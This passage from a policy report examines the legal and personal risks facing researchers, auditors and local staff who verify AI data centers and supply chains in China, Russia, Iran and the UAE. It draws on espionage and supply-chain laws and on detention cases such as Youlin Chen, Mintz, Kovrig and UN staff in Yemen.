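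In April 2026 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued rules on supply-chain security known as Order 834. Lawyers disagree about how much Article 13, which covers investigations inside China, changed. *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, describes the article as a ban on unauthorised audits. But the firm's own translation covers only people who break some other Chinese law or rule while investigating supply chains. *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026), by the American firm Debevoise, also takes a narrower view, that the article restates existing prohibitions.

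The narrower reading fits the text better. But according to Geopolitechs' *China Moves to Shield Supply Chains and Formalize Retaliation Powers*, a published question-and-answer on the rules describes unauthorised collection of supply-chain data in China as prohibited. A local official who reads only the question-and-answer may act on the broader reading.

### Russia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates

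Russia's treason law, Article 275 of its Criminal Code, applies only to Russian citizens. It covers passing on state secrets and also any "other assistance" to a foreign state or organisation in activities against Russia's security. Sharing public information could therefore count as treason if a court accepted that its purpose was to assist such activities. The maximum sentence has been life imprisonment since 2023.

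Article 275.1 of Russia's Criminal Code, added in 2022, punishes "confidential cooperation" with a foreign state or organisation by three to eight years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the citizen meant to help activities he knew were directed against Russia's security, but not that he handed anything over. An engineer could commit the offence by agreeing to talk. Prosecutors could also use the encrypted messages that protect him from discovery as evidence that the relationship was confidential.

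Russian prosecutors can also declare a foreign organisation "undesirable" without going to court. A Russian who organises its activities then faces up to six years in prison, and one who takes part faces up to four years if he has already received an administrative penalty for doing so. Since 2021 these penalties have also applied to Russians abroad. A verification group that was legal when it hired a researcher might be declared undesirable after it publishes her findings.

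Iran's parliament passed a harsher espionage law within days of the June 2025 war with Israel. The Guardian Council, which vets legislation, sent it back, partly because of unclear wording, and a revised version came into force that October. The revised law treats intelligence work for Israel, the United States or other hostile states and groups as "corruption on earth", which carries the death penalty. It also punishes sending certain images or information to hostile media and using unlicensed satellite internet equipment such as Starlink.

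An Iranian who sends an American nonprofit a photograph of a data center could argue that the nonprofit is neither a state nor an intelligence service. Whether that argument worked would depend on whether officials and judges regard the nonprofit as a hostile group. Iran also bans satellite internet, one of the few ways to send a file without using an Iranian network.

The United Arab Emirates is building some of the largest AI data centers outside the United States and China, including a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Its penal code treats economic, industrial and scientific information as a defence secret if normally only officials would know it and the national interest requires secrecy. Passing such secrets to a foreign state can bring life imprisonment. The UAE's 2021 cybercrime law also protects confidential government and business data. A technician who copied power readings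 might therefore face prison even if the site had no military use.

### Five tasks under Chinese law

The table lists the provision that seems most likely to apply to each task, assuming the site is not openly military. The fines for sending data come from Article 48 of the Data Security Law.

| Task | Relevant provision | Who is liable | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographing a data center | Surveying and Mapping Law, if the photographs amount to mapping | a foreigner or foreign organisation without approval | 1 million yuan and an order to leave |
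| Collecting published tenders | Counter-Espionage Law, Article 54, if officials call the collection illegal but not criminal | the researcher and anyone who knowingly helps | 15 days' detention and usually 50,000 yuan |
| Interviewing an engineer | Criminal Law, Article 111, if the answers contain secrets or intelligence | the engineer and the interviewer | life, or death in extreme cases |
| Sending power data abroad | Data Security Law, Article 36, if the data go to a foreign enforcement body | the company or person in China that sends them | 5 million yuan for a company, 500,000 for a responsible person |
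| Forwarding a leaked document | Criminal Law, Article 111 | whoever provides it to the foreign recipient | life, or death in extreme cases |

Prosecutors could bring more serious charges for the lighter tasks. If a court decided that photographs or power data were intelligence, Article 111 would apply to those too, normally with a maximum sentence of five years unless the material caused serious harm. Published tenders are the safest material, but the court's definition of intelligence includes things that should not be public, so a tender that a county office put online by mistake could qualify.

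The interview is more dangerous than it looks because neither person controls what the other says. An interviewer may ask an engineer only about working hours and be told that the night shift restarts a training run for the army. She now holds that information and may have a duty to report the engineer.

Under Russian law, an interview with an engineer could be an offence even before the engineer answered a question. In Iran, sending a photograph could be as dangerous as taking it, depending on who received it. In the UAE, forwarding an internal company document could break the cybercrime law even if it contained no government secret.

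### Citizens, dual nationals and visitors

Article 111 of China's Criminal Law applies to both Chinese citizens and foreigners. In Russia, passing secrets abroad is treason for a citizen, punishable by up to life in prison, and espionage for a foreigner, punishable by up to 20 years.

Foreigners can usually go home eventually. China can order a foreigner who breaks the Counter-Espionage Law to leave, or deport him and bar him from returning for ten years, which could end a China specialist's career. The Ministry of State Security's decision is final, but people who are fined or briefly detained can ask for a review and then sue.

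China can stop its citizens from leaving the country without suspecting them of a crime. One law lets the state security ministry bar citizens from going abroad if it thinks they may harm national security there. Under the same law, the ministry must suspect foreigners of espionage to stop them from leaving. Order 834 has its own exit restrictions, which Debevoise thinks could also affect foreigners working in China.

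The 1963 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations entitles a detained foreigner to contact his consulate. Consular officers may visit him and help him find a lawyer, but they cannot get him released or see secret evidence. In Chinese national security cases, the police can hold a suspect for up to six months outside the ordinary detention system, and his lawyer needs permission to see him. A consular visit may then be his only contact with anyone he trusts.

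A local partner who is a citizen only of the state concerned has no foreign consulate to call. A dual national may also be left without consular help. China and Iran do not recognise dual nationality, Russia treats a Russian with a second passport as only Russian, and all three may refuse the other country's diplomats access. The United States has an agreement with China that people who enter on an American passport and a Chinese visa count as Americans for consular access, so the documents a dual national uses at the border can matter a great deal. An organisation that sends an American to China should know whether China also considers her a Chinese citizen.

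Some Chinese criminal laws also apply to acts committed abroad. An analyst who lives abroad but is still a Chinese citizen could do work that is legal there and be arrested for it when she visits her parents in China.

### The case for these laws and the objections

Foreign intelligence services do operate in these countries. In May 2025 the CIA published videos in Mandarin inviting Chinese officials to make contact. When Israel attacked Iran the following month, the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, released footage of its agents operating inside Iran.

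Chinese officials defend their laws by pointing to foreign spying. *Numerous espionage activities thwarted since Counter-Espionage Law revision* (Liu, 2024), a Global Times article, credits the revised law with helping to stop several foreign operations, including one by Britain's MI6. Outsiders can seldom check such claims. *Counter-Espionage Law revised to safeguard national security* (Cao, 2023) reports that the revision also clarified that cyberattacks on state bodies count as espionage, which few governments would dispute. A legislative official defended the mapping penalties in China Daily in 2017 by saying that many people and organisations overseas had begun collecting China's economic, military and geological information. Xinhua's *China issues regulations on industrial, supply chain security* (2026) gives the aims of Order 834 as preventing supply-chain risks and protecting economic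 stability.

Critics mostly accept that states may punish spying, but they object that people cannot tell in advance what is illegal. Human rights groups make this complaint about the charge of "corruption on earth" in Iran, where someone who misjudges the law can be executed. Russian defence lawyers make it about the term "other assistance". Vague laws can also suppress harmless work even without prosecutions, because cautious researchers will avoid anything that might be covered.

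Open societies have broad laws too. Britain's National Security Act 2023 allows life imprisonment for obtaining protected information for a purpose prejudicial to the country's "safety or interests", wording almost as loose as China's. But British prosecutors must also connect the act to a foreign power, and a defendant can challenge their interpretation of the law in an independent court. A nonprofit investigating a secret data center in Britain would therefore have a defense that one in China lacks.

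The security argument justifies punishing someone who steals job logs or maps a military site, but it is a much weaker reason for leaving people unsure whether they may collect published tenders. A government worried about espionage could list the sources that researchers may safely use. It would lose little, since foreign intelligence services can already read published tenders.

### When a foreign law requires the check

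Companies can be punished in one country for making a check and in another for failing to make it. The US Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act presumes that goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang involve forced labour, and importers must produce clear and convincing evidence to the contrary. Much of that evidence has to come from suppliers in China. Debevoise thinks Order 834's limits on collecting information probably cover unapproved audits to gather this evidence, and perhaps audits under the EU's due diligence directive. It thinks ordinary requests for information in a business deal are unlikely to be a problem.

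Article 15 of Order 834 may apply to a company that avoids the audit by dropping the supplier. It lets the authorities investigate foreign companies that break off normal transactions or discriminate against Chinese partners, and then restrict their trade, investment and staff. Investigation rules followed in June 2026. They let the commerce ministry carry out inspections outside China and reach a finding on the available evidence if a company does not cooperate, according to Akin Gump's *China’s Mechanism for Industrial and Supply Chain Resilience and Security* (2026).

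An American server maker has a similar problem with AI chips. US export rules forbid it to ship goods it knows a buyer will divert, and it is expected to resolve any warning signs before shipping. So it may ask a Chinese distributor which building the servers will go to. If the distributor's employee answers, he could be disclosing a sensitive location. If he refuses and the server maker cancels the sale, the distributor can ask the ministry to investigate.

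A second set of State Council rules from April 2026, Order 835, deals with foreign laws that China considers unlawfully extraterritorial. Once the justice ministry has identified such a measure, nobody may carry it out or help others do so. Chinese people and companies, including foreign firms' Chinese subsidiaries, can apply for a waiver, and anyone in China who suffers a loss can sue. China can also put those who "promote" such a measure on a list of malicious entities, freeze their assets and deny them visas. This could affect a think tank whose report on smuggled chips led to new American sanctions.

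China has rarely used its older powers of this kind, which Debevoise says makes the practical risk hard to judge. In October 2025 the commerce ministry said it had blacklisted only a very small number of foreign companies. China did blacklist PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, in February 2025 over its treatment of Xinjiang products. Zhong Lun also describes how a Nanjing court helped a Chinese company recover more than 80 million yuan from a foreign partner that had stopped paying because of another country's sanctions.

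Akin Gump advises companies to present their case to the ministry, ask for talks between governments and seek exemptions. A multinational has the resources to do this, but the Chinese employee who asked the distributor for the address does not, and his employer's duty under American law is no defence in a Chinese court.

In 2004, US officials agreed to arrange visits to check exported goods in China through the country's commerce ministry, which partly avoids this conflict. The visits are lawful because the Chinese government has approved them. But the government learns from the request which buyer the Americans want to check, and the buyer may have time to move the goods.

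## Documented harm to local staff, researchers and auditors

There is no publicly known case of a state detaining or prosecuting someone for checking its AI training on behalf of outsiders. That is only slightly reassuring, because hardly anyone does such work on the ground yet. Even if thirty people had each spent a year visiting data centers and interviewing engineers in closed states, and all had come home safely, their record would still be compatible with an annual risk of almost 10% at the usual 95% confidence level.

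The closest cases from other fields involve people who traced supply chains, arranged paid interviews with experts, left sensors outdoors or took measurements to check whether a state was testing nuclear weapons. An AI verifier might do any of these things, often under the same secrecy laws. Cases involving aid workers and war-zone investigators are much less comparable.

### A scientist who monitored nuclear tests

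The case closest to AI verification is that of Youlin Chen, a seismologist who studies how to detect underground nuclear tests. He was born in China, became an American citizen in 2011 and works for a US government contractor. Chinese state security officers arrested him at Beijing's airport on 5 November 2024, when he was about to fly home after seeing his family and lecturing at two universities, according to The Straits Times' *Wife of US seismologist held in China says Trump will ask Xi*.

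*US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months* (Valerio and McCarthy, 2026) describes the detention of a researcher whose work the US State Department and the Air Force Research Laboratory funded. One report from that work, dated December 2020, used recordings from across Asia, including stations in China, to improve estimates of a nuclear test's power. China charged him with espionage in May 2025. His wife, Yufang Rong, says that he published his research openly, worked with Chinese scientists and never held a security clearance. China's foreign ministry denies that the detention is wrongful and says its courts follow the law.

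According to The Straits Times' *China detains US seismologist who has studied North Korean nuclear tests*, Rong says Chinese officials have interrogated Chen more than 100 times about his work on North Korean tests, and that his lawyer could not see him for the first 13 months of his detention. American diplomats may visit him for about half an hour a month, with Chinese officials in the room. On 30 September 2026, Donald Trump said he had asked Xi Jinping to release Chen, the South Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun reported. By then Chen had spent almost 23 months in custody.

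Chen's supporters suspect that China wants his help in hiding its own nuclear tests. A state can weaken the shock wave from a nuclear explosion by setting off the bomb in a large underground chamber, and the United States accuses China of trying this in June 2020. China denies that the test took place, and outsiders cannot confirm why it arrested Chen. If his supporters are right, a state might also arrest someone for knowing how verifiers find hidden AI clusters, even if she carried no secrets. But the American military paid for part of Chen's research, and an AI researcher who lived on charitable grants might look less suspicious.

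In June 2026, China arrested another American scholar, Min Zin, who runs a think tank on his native Myanmar. He had flown to Kunming at the invitation of a Chinese academic institution, according to sources cited in NPR's *China arrests a U.S. scholar with a history of Myanmar activism* (2026). Officers detained him on arrival, and the foreign ministry said he was suspected of espionage. His arrest suggests that an invitation from a Chinese institution does not protect a visitor from the security service, although his research has little in common with AI verification.

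### Corporate investigators and auditors in China

In 2013 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) hired ChinaWhys, a small firm run by Peter Humphrey, a British former journalist, and his wife Yu Yingzeng, an American born in China. Anonymous emails had accused GSK of bribing Chinese doctors, and someone had then sent its headquarters a sex tape of its China chief, Mark Reilly. According to Judge McKee (2018) in *Humphrey v. GlaxoSmithKline PLC*, the couple agreed to investigate a former employee whom GSK suspected. GSK's staff in China later asked them to trace more emails and find out which Chinese agencies were investigating the company.

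Police raided the firm's office and the couple's home that July. Prosecutors accused them of illegally obtaining Chinese citizens' personal data and selling it to clients. China Daily (2014) called the case the first prosecution of foreigners for conducting an illegal investigation. At a one-day trial in August 2014, they admitted buying personal information from three Chinese companies but said it made up only a small part of their reports, according to VOA. They also said they had not known this was a crime. The court sentenced Humphrey to two and a half years in prison and Yu to two. It fined him 200,000 yuan and her 150,000, according to The Japan Times (2014).

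China released and deported the couple in June 2015, after about 23 months. Humphrey says in the BBC's *Humphrey shattered by time in Chinese jail* that prison officials withheld treatment for a prostate problem because he would not sign a confession, and that the problem had become a tumour. The emails about bribery turned out to be true. A Chinese court convicted Reilly, and China fined GSK $492 million. The couple then sued GSK in the United States, alleging that company officials had known the truth when they hired them. An appeals court rejected their racketeering claim because they had suffered their losses in China.

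The couple admitted buying the data, so their case is not a clear example of a state punishing lawful research. But the police may have noticed them only because of the GSK affair, since they had worked in China for years before it. Investigators who trace AI chips seldom need household records, but they might be tempted to buy similar data to check that an anonymous source works at a data center.

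Labour auditors are a closer match for chip investigators, because both ask suppliers questions whose answers may lead to American trade restrictions. Verité, an American nonprofit, checked factories for brands such as Apple through an affiliate in Shenzhen. In April 2021 Chinese authorities spent several days questioning at least seven people who worked with it, according to Axios' *State Dept. fears Chinese threats to labor auditors* (2021). *China closes U.S. labour auditor as tensions mount over forced labour allegations* (Wei, Xiao and Moss, 2021) reports that security forces also raided the affiliate's office, and that the authorities then closed it.

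The Wire China's *Crisis of Confidence* (2022) differs slightly, giving eight staff and a raid in late 2021, but the earlier reports make April much more likely. No charges against the staff are publicly known. The authorities ended Verité's audits in China without having to prove that anyone broke the law.

In March 2023, Chinese authorities closed the Mintz Group's Beijing office and detained five Chinese employees. The American company investigates businesses for their prospective partners and investors. Mintz said it had a licence and had always followed the law, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *US due diligence firm Mintz Group says 5 Chinese staff in Beijing* (2023). A foreign ministry spokesperson said the company was suspected of "illegal business operations".

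That July, Beijing's statistics bureau fined Mintz 10.69 million yuan (about $1.5 million) for carrying out "foreign-related statistical investigations" without approval. CNN (2023) reported that the bureau counted 37 such projects between March 2019 and July 2022. This is nearly one a month, so the bureau had apparently classed some of the company's routine work as illegal. If a foreign group paid residents to count AI chips across Chinese data centers, that work would fit the bureau's description even better.

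Mintz paid a fine it could afford, but five of its employees were detained for about two years. The company announced in March 2025 that all five were free, without saying when China had released them. Wong (2025), in *China frees Mintz employees as it woos top global companies*, describes the release as an apparent effort to attract foreign investment. Reuters' *China releases Mintz employees after two year detention company says* reports that sources had earlier said Mintz had looked into possible forced labour in supply chains linked to Xinjiang. This could explain the raid, but neither the fine nor the ministry's statement confirms it.

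Capvision, a company based in Shanghai and New York, put clients in touch with experts on Chinese industries. In May 2023 state media revealed that state security officers had raided several of its offices and accused it of helping to leak sensitive military information abroad. State television also reported that a court had sentenced one of the experts, a researcher at a state-owned company, to six years in prison for providing state secrets. Capvision promised to respect national security rules.

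The researcher had accepted money to answer clients' questions, as an engineer might accept money from a foreign group for an interview about a data center. He received the longest known sentence in the 2023 crackdown on consulting firms, although he was neither the client who wanted the information nor an employee of the firm that arranged the calls. Outsiders have not seen the evidence, so the case against him may have been sound. In April 2023, police also questioned staff at the Shanghai office of Bain & Company, a large American consultancy, but no long detention there became public.

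### A policy researcher and a diplomatic dispute

Michael Kovrig, a former Canadian diplomat, studied security in north-east Asia for the International Crisis Group, a nonprofit that tries to prevent wars. He mostly talked to officials and scholars and published reports. Chinese officers detained him in Beijing on 10 December 2018. Prosecutors accused him of spying, and a court tried him behind closed doors in March 2021 but never announced a verdict. He has said he was held in solitary confinement for nearly six months and interrogated for up to nine hours a day.

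Nine days before Kovrig's arrest, Canada had detained Meng Wanzhou, a senior executive at Huawei, at the request of the United States. China released Kovrig on 24 September 2021, after 1,019 days, within hours of Meng leaving Canada under a deal with American prosecutors. The Chinese government denied any connection and said it had granted him bail on medical grounds. The timing makes that very hard to believe. It also means that no change to his research, short of staying out of China, would necessarily have protected him.

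Michael Spavor, a Canadian businessman who organised trips to North Korea, was arrested on the same day as Kovrig and released on the same flight. A Chinese court had sentenced him to 11 years for spying. Spavor later alleged that Kovrig had passed on information from their conversations without telling him that it would reach Canadian and allied intelligence services. Kovrig has rejected any suggestion that either man was a spy, and Canada reached a settlement with Spavor in 2024. Whoever is right, a source can suffer for how others use his information, so an engineer who describes her data center to a think tank would have reason to ask who else will read the notes.

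Kovrig's case is a good comparison for a foreign researcher who visits China to discuss AI policy, but a worse one for a local partner, because a government gains little bargaining power by arresting its own citizens.

### Sensors in Iran and Tunisia

In January 2018 Iran's Revolutionary Guards began arresting members of the Persian Wildlife Heritage Foundation, a conservation group. They had been counting Asiatic cheetahs with camera traps, which photograph passing animals. The Guards accused the group of using environmental work as a cover for spying on military sites. Kavous Seyed-Emami, an Iranian-Canadian professor and one of the founders, died in prison about two weeks after his arrest. Officials called his death a suicide, which his family disputes. Iran then kept his widow, also a Canadian citizen, from leaving the country until October 2019.

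The other eight detainees received sentences of four to ten years, with Niloufar Bayani and Morad Tahbaz receiving the longest. Iran's intelligence ministry had found no evidence that the detainees were spies, according to the head of the country's environment department, but the Guards and the courts ignored this finding. Bayani wrote that interrogators had threatened her with torture and sexual assault. Tahbaz, who also holds American and British citizenship, left Iran in a prisoner exchange in September 2023. Bayani and the last of her colleagues left prison in April 2024, after more than six years.

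Someone who left a thermal camera or a power sensor near a suspected data center would be deliberately doing what the Guards accused the conservationists of doing. It did not help the conservationists that their cameras were meant for cheetahs, or that anyone can check a wildlife photograph. The disagreement between the Guards and the intelligence ministry suggests that a permit from one part of a government may not protect its holder from another.

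Moncef Kartas, a Tunisian-German arms expert on the UN panel that monitors the arms embargo on Libya, had more formal protection. Tunisian police arrested him at Tunis airport on 26 March 2019 and accused him of spying. The evidence included a cheap radio receiver that picks up the position signals aircraft broadcast, an obvious tool for a panel looking for illegal arms flights.

The UN argued that Kartas had immunity as an expert on an official mission, but Tunisia disputed this. A court released him on bail on 21 May, after eight weeks, and he left the country. His UN status did not prevent his arrest, although pressure from the UN may have shortened his detention. The staff of a future AI inspectorate could have similar status, but a nonprofit's staff would not. Tunisia also had a freer press and more independent courts in 2019 than China or Iran, so the same device might have led to a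 much longer detention in either country.

### UN investigators in Congo and local staff in Yemen

Michael Sharp, an American, and Zaida Catalán, a Swede, were members of the UN group of experts on the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They were investigating armed groups and massacres in the Kasai region when gunmen killed them on 12 March 2017. Peacekeepers found their bodies two weeks later. The four Congolese who had travelled with them, interpreter Betu Tshintela and three motorcycle drivers, have not been found.

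A Congolese military court sentenced about 50 people to death for the murders in January 2022, many of them in their absence. The prosecution blamed a militia, but journalists and the victims' families have questioned whether state agents were involved. Radio France Internationale and other outlets reported that a recording of a meeting the day before the murders shows that people interpreting for the experts turned a warning about the journey into an assurance that it was safe. If so, the experts could not judge the danger because they depended on others to interpret.

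This comparison is weak for a Chinese or Gulf data center, where the main danger is the police, not a militia. It applies better to how such missions distribute risk. The interpreter and drivers took the same road as the experts but had less say in where to go, and the public learned much less about what happened to them.

Yemen has the largest group of cases. The Houthis, an armed movement that controls the capital, Sanaa, have seized UN employees in several waves and have held some since 2021. They held 70 current and five former UN employees in November 2026, according to the latest UN figures, reported in The New Arab's *UN accused of failing to protect Yemeni staff after employee dies*. The number of current employees had fallen from 73 in June because the Houthis released two in October and another died. Including workers from other organisations, the total is probably more than 100.

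Most of these employees delivered aid. The World Food Programme alone had 38 staff in detention at the start of October. The Houthis accuse the detainees of espionage but have offered no evidence, Arab News' *Houthi detentions mean aid is ‘untenable’ in militia-held Yemen, UN says* reported. At least eight aid and human rights workers have been referred for trial on spying charges since 18 August 2026 and could be sentenced to death, according to Human Rights Watch research described in Patrika's *यमन में हूतियों की कैद में 77 UN कर्मचारी* (2026). They include two UN employees and a UN consultant.

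Mohamed al-Shami worked for the UN human rights office, a job closer to verification than delivering food is. The Houthis arrested him in June 2024, in raids that took 13 UN staff, and did not let his family visit or speak to him. His death became public on 31 October 2026. Xinhua's *UN calls for release of staffers detained by Houthis* (2026) reports that his family believes he died about a month earlier. The US embassy, however, says the Houthis kept his body for months and told relatives he was well. He was the second UN employee known to have died in Houthi custody. The first, Ahmed Ba'alawi of the World Food Programme, died in February 2025, 18 days after his arrest.

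The UN says its Yemeni employees have the same immunity for official acts as its other personnel (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for release of personnel detained by Houthis in Yemen* (2026)). The Houthis have ignored this immunity, and in November they broadcast a video of one detainee making what the UN called a "visibly forced statement". A UN spokesman said that appeals to the Security Council and to influential countries had not produced the results the UN needed (Yeni Şafak's *UN condemns broadcast of coerced statement* (2026)). An AI verification body would probably have less influence than the UN, which feeds many of the people the Houthis govern.

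The Houthis are a wartime authority that few governments recognise, so their conduct is a poor guide to what China would do. But it does show that legal status may give a local employee little protection when the people detaining her do not care about their standing abroad.

### Whether local staff fare worse

People who write about fieldwork often say that local staff bear most of the risk. The table shows whether the cases above fit that claim. "None known" means no detention has become public.

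| Case | Local people | Foreign and dual nationals |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaWhys, 2013 | none known | two held for about 23 months |
| Verité, 2021 | at least seven questioned, office closed | none known |
| Mintz, 2023 | five held for about two years | none known |
| Capvision, 2023 | one expert sentenced to six years | none known |
| Kovrig, 2018 | none known | held for 1,019 days |
| Chen, 2024 | none known | held for almost 23 months by September 2026 |
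| Iranian conservationists, 2018 | the last freed after more than six years | one died in custody, one left after five years and eight months |
| UN experts in Congo, 2017 | four missing | two killed |
| Kartas, 2019 | none known | held for eight weeks |
| UN staff in Yemen | 75 current and former staff held in November 2026, two deaths | 15 confined for several days in October 2025 |

The strongest evidence that local staff are treated worse than foreign staff comes from Yemen, where the same authority dealt with both groups at the same time. In October 2025 the Houthis stormed a UN compound in Sanaa with 15 foreign employees inside. Within days they let the foreigners move freely, and 12 of them flew out. All the UN staff who remained in Houthi prisons were Yemeni.

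Most UN employees in the area are Yemeni, but that explains only part of the difference in detentions between Yemeni and foreign staff. If nine in ten employees were Yemeni and the Houthis chose people at random, the chance that all 70 current employees in detention would be Yemeni would be less than one in a thousand. This figure is approximate because the arrests came in groups, but the gap is too large to be an accident.

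The five Mintz employees and the owners of ChinaWhys all spent roughly two years in Chinese custody, and Kovrig spent nearly three, so these cases do not show that a foreign passport shortens a detention. Foreigners can be more useful to a government than its own citizens if it wants something in return for their release. Iran held Tahbaz for only about seven months less than his Iranian colleagues, and the United States had to exchange prisoners to get him out.

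Detainees with foreign passports do have a foreign government asking about them. Two American presidents have negotiated over prisoners in these cases, and diplomats visit Chen every month. The Mintz employees had no comparable advocate, only their company and its lawyers.

Local partners are also more exposed because they do the work inside the country. Verité's managers lived in the United States, where Chinese police could not question them. If an AI verification group kept its analysts abroad and hired residents to visit buildings, nearly everyone arrested would be a resident, even if the police treated everyone equally.

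Several of the foreigners in the table don't fit neatly into either group. Yu, Chen, Kartas and Tahbaz, like Seyed-Emami, had roots in the state that arrested them and a passport from another country. They had family to visit, spoke the language and could do work that other foreigners couldn't, so they were within reach of the police more often. An organisation that sends such a person because she will blend in may be sending the employee at greatest risk.

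### Surveys of journalists and companies

Surveys can pick up pressure that is more common than arrest but less likely to make the news, such as a police visit to an interpreter's parents. The Foreign Correspondents' Club of China asked its 166 members about their experiences in 2022, and 102 replied. Of those, 45% said someone had pressured, harassed or intimidated their Chinese colleagues at least once, up from 40% the year before. The share who said a source had suffered for talking to them, for example through questioning or detention, rose from 26% to 38%.

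The first figure leaves out the 64 members who did not reply. The share among all members could be anywhere from about 28%, if none of those 64 had seen such pressure, to about 66%, if all of them had. Even 28% would mean that pressure on Chinese colleagues was common.

The survey counts correspondents, not assistants, so two reporters in one office may have described the same incident. It also cannot show how serious the typical incident was, because the 45% figure would count a phone call from an official the same as a long detention. Haze Fan, a Chinese citizen who worked for Bloomberg in Beijing, spent more than a year in custody after officers took her from her home in December 2020.

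AI investigators who interview people in China are in a fairly similar position to foreign correspondents, since both need interpreters and sources. But correspondents often report on protests and human rights, which attract the police. An investigator who asks about a building's power supply may attract less attention until an official decides that the building is sensitive.

Surveys of companies are less informative about due diligence, the checks that a firm makes on its partners and suppliers. The European Union Chamber of Commerce in China surveyed its members in early 2025, and a record 73% of the 503 respondents said that business there had become more difficult. This figure covers difficulties from weak demand to new regulations, so it does not show how many respondents had abandoned a check on a supplier or why. According to Reuters, foreign business groups said the 2023 crackdown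 had damaged investors' confidence. Managers' confidence is also an indirect measure of harm, because the managers who answer such surveys seldom carry out supplier checks themselves.

A better survey would ask investigators and auditors themselves how many inquiries they had attempted in the past year, how many they had dropped, and whether anyone had questioned their local staff. It would have to protect the respondents, because the police would want a list of people who admit to such work.

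### Why these cases give no rate of harm

Calculating the risk per person or per visit requires knowing how many people were harmed and how many did the work. Neither number is known for AI verification or for any of the fields above. For example, five publicly known detentions would imply a true rate of 20% in a field of 500 investigators where one case in twenty is reported, but 0.02% in a field of 50,000 where half are reported.

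Families and employers often have good reason to keep an arrest quiet. The American government classified Chen as wrongfully detained in March 2026 but did not announce it, to leave room for diplomacy. The press first reported his case in July, 20 months after his arrest. If the arrest of a Boston scientist with American officials working for his release could go unreported for that long, the arrest of a driver in western China might never be reported. Harm to local people is therefore probably more underreported than harm to foreigners.

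People who finish the job safely are also hard to count, because they have no reason to publicise it. Auditors visit a great many Chinese factories, and presumably most of them are not harmed. The cases in this section alone would make ordinary commercial checks in China seem much more dangerous than they are.

Arrests could fall, even to zero, because the state had frightened everyone off rather than because the work had become safer. More auditors refused to work in Xinjiang after the US government's warning of July 2020, according to Law360's *Mitigating supply chain risks related to Uighur forced labor*.

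It is also unclear from the cases how much of the danger came from the work itself. China may have wanted leverage over Canada when it arrested Kovrig, and the Houthis may want leverage over the UN. Even so, the work put these people where the authorities could detain them and provided a plausible accusation. An organisation planning a visit can use the cases to learn what its staff might be accused of and how long they might be held, but it has to estimate the likelihood of detention from current local advice, and that estimate is likely to be rough.

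## Spying, hacking and pressure on verification organisations

A verification organisation can lose its access, sources and credibility even if none of its staff are detained. Governments want its findings, partly because an inspector can enter buildings that a spy cannot, so the state being inspected has reason to suspect that the organisation serves its rivals. Once one organisation is found to have given cover to spies, officials are likely to suspect the others.

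A spying scandal at one organisation could lead to arrests at another over innocent equipment, because it makes security officers more suspicious of inspectors in general. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an officer finds an inspector carrying an antenna he cannot identify, and he thinks a spy is ten times more likely than an honest inspector to carry one. If he had assumed that 5% of foreign inspectors were spies, he would now put the chance that she is one at about 34%. If an earlier scandal had raised his starting figure to 20%, he would put it at about 71%.

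### American spying through UN inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent and paid for most of its staff. UNSCOM put cameras at weapons plants and research sites. At first its inspectors drove out to collect the tapes, but in March 1996, with Iraq's consent, it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations.

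According to Gellman (1999), a Washington Post reporter, the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas in the relays that picked up Iraqi army communications, which helped American military planners but generally had nothing to do with forbidden weapons. The United States told neither Rolf Ekeus, who then ran UNSCOM, nor his successor, Richard Butler.

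UNSCOM's leaders did know about a separate operation that intercepted the radio messages Iraq used to hide its weapons. The Clinton administration confirmed this operation and said UNSCOM had asked for it. But the United States gave UNSCOM what was relevant to disarmament and kept the rest, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. Press reports said the intercepted material had helped the United States choose targets for the December 1998 air strikes.

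Gellman's account of the hidden antennas relies on unnamed officials and on documents that outsiders have not seen. Ekeus doubted the account because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relays apart and should have noticed the antennas. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reported that a White House spokesman insisted that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM. But American spokesmen would not repeat their earlier categorical denials to Gellman.

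Officials told Gellman that they had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control and had judged discovery unlikely. That may have been reasonable for one operation, but exposure damages every inspectorate. An operation with a 5% chance of exposure each year has about a 14% chance over three years, and if agencies run ten such operations, the chance that at least one is exposed is about 79%.

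The inspections had ended before the first detailed reports of spying appeared in January 1999. Iraq had banned them in August 1998 and stopped the remaining monitoring in October. The reports made inspections harder to restart, and *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (Crossette, 1999) describes officials who also worried about other UN disarmament work. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors did not enter Iraq until November 2002. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* says that Iraq worked on forbidden missiles while the inspectors were away.

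An AI inspectorate would be even more tempting to intelligence agencies. Its cameras and network sensors would sit inside data centers that may also do military work, and few people could tell whether a sensor recorded more than it should.

### The vaccination campaign in Pakistan

In 2011 the CIA used a Pakistani doctor's hepatitis B vaccination campaign in Abbottabad to try to get DNA from children in the house where it suspected Osama bin Laden was living. The Guardian revealed this that July, about two months after American forces killed bin Laden. The Taliban then used the story in propaganda against vaccines.

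Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, compared vaccination rates among children who were due for vaccines before and after the disclosure, in districts with more and less support for Islamist parties. They attributed any extra fall in the districts with more support to the disclosure and the propaganda that followed. They found declines of 23% to 39%. New Atlas describes the 39% figure as the decline in districts with high support, so it does not apply to the whole country.

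In an earlier version of the study, the estimated decline was 12% to 20% for each standard deviation increase in support for Islamist parties. A standard deviation measures how much districts typically differ in that support. Medical Xpress (2021) reported that the decline was larger for girls than for boys.

The method assumes that vaccination would have followed the same trend in both groups of districts if the story had stayed secret. But fighting or local Taliban bans could have affected vaccination in the more Islamist districts independently of the disclosure. Even so, the study is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, and it is one of the few attempts to measure how a proven case of cover affected people who had no part in it. The researchers explain in a brief for the Cato Institute that the disclosure lent credibility to rumours already circulating.

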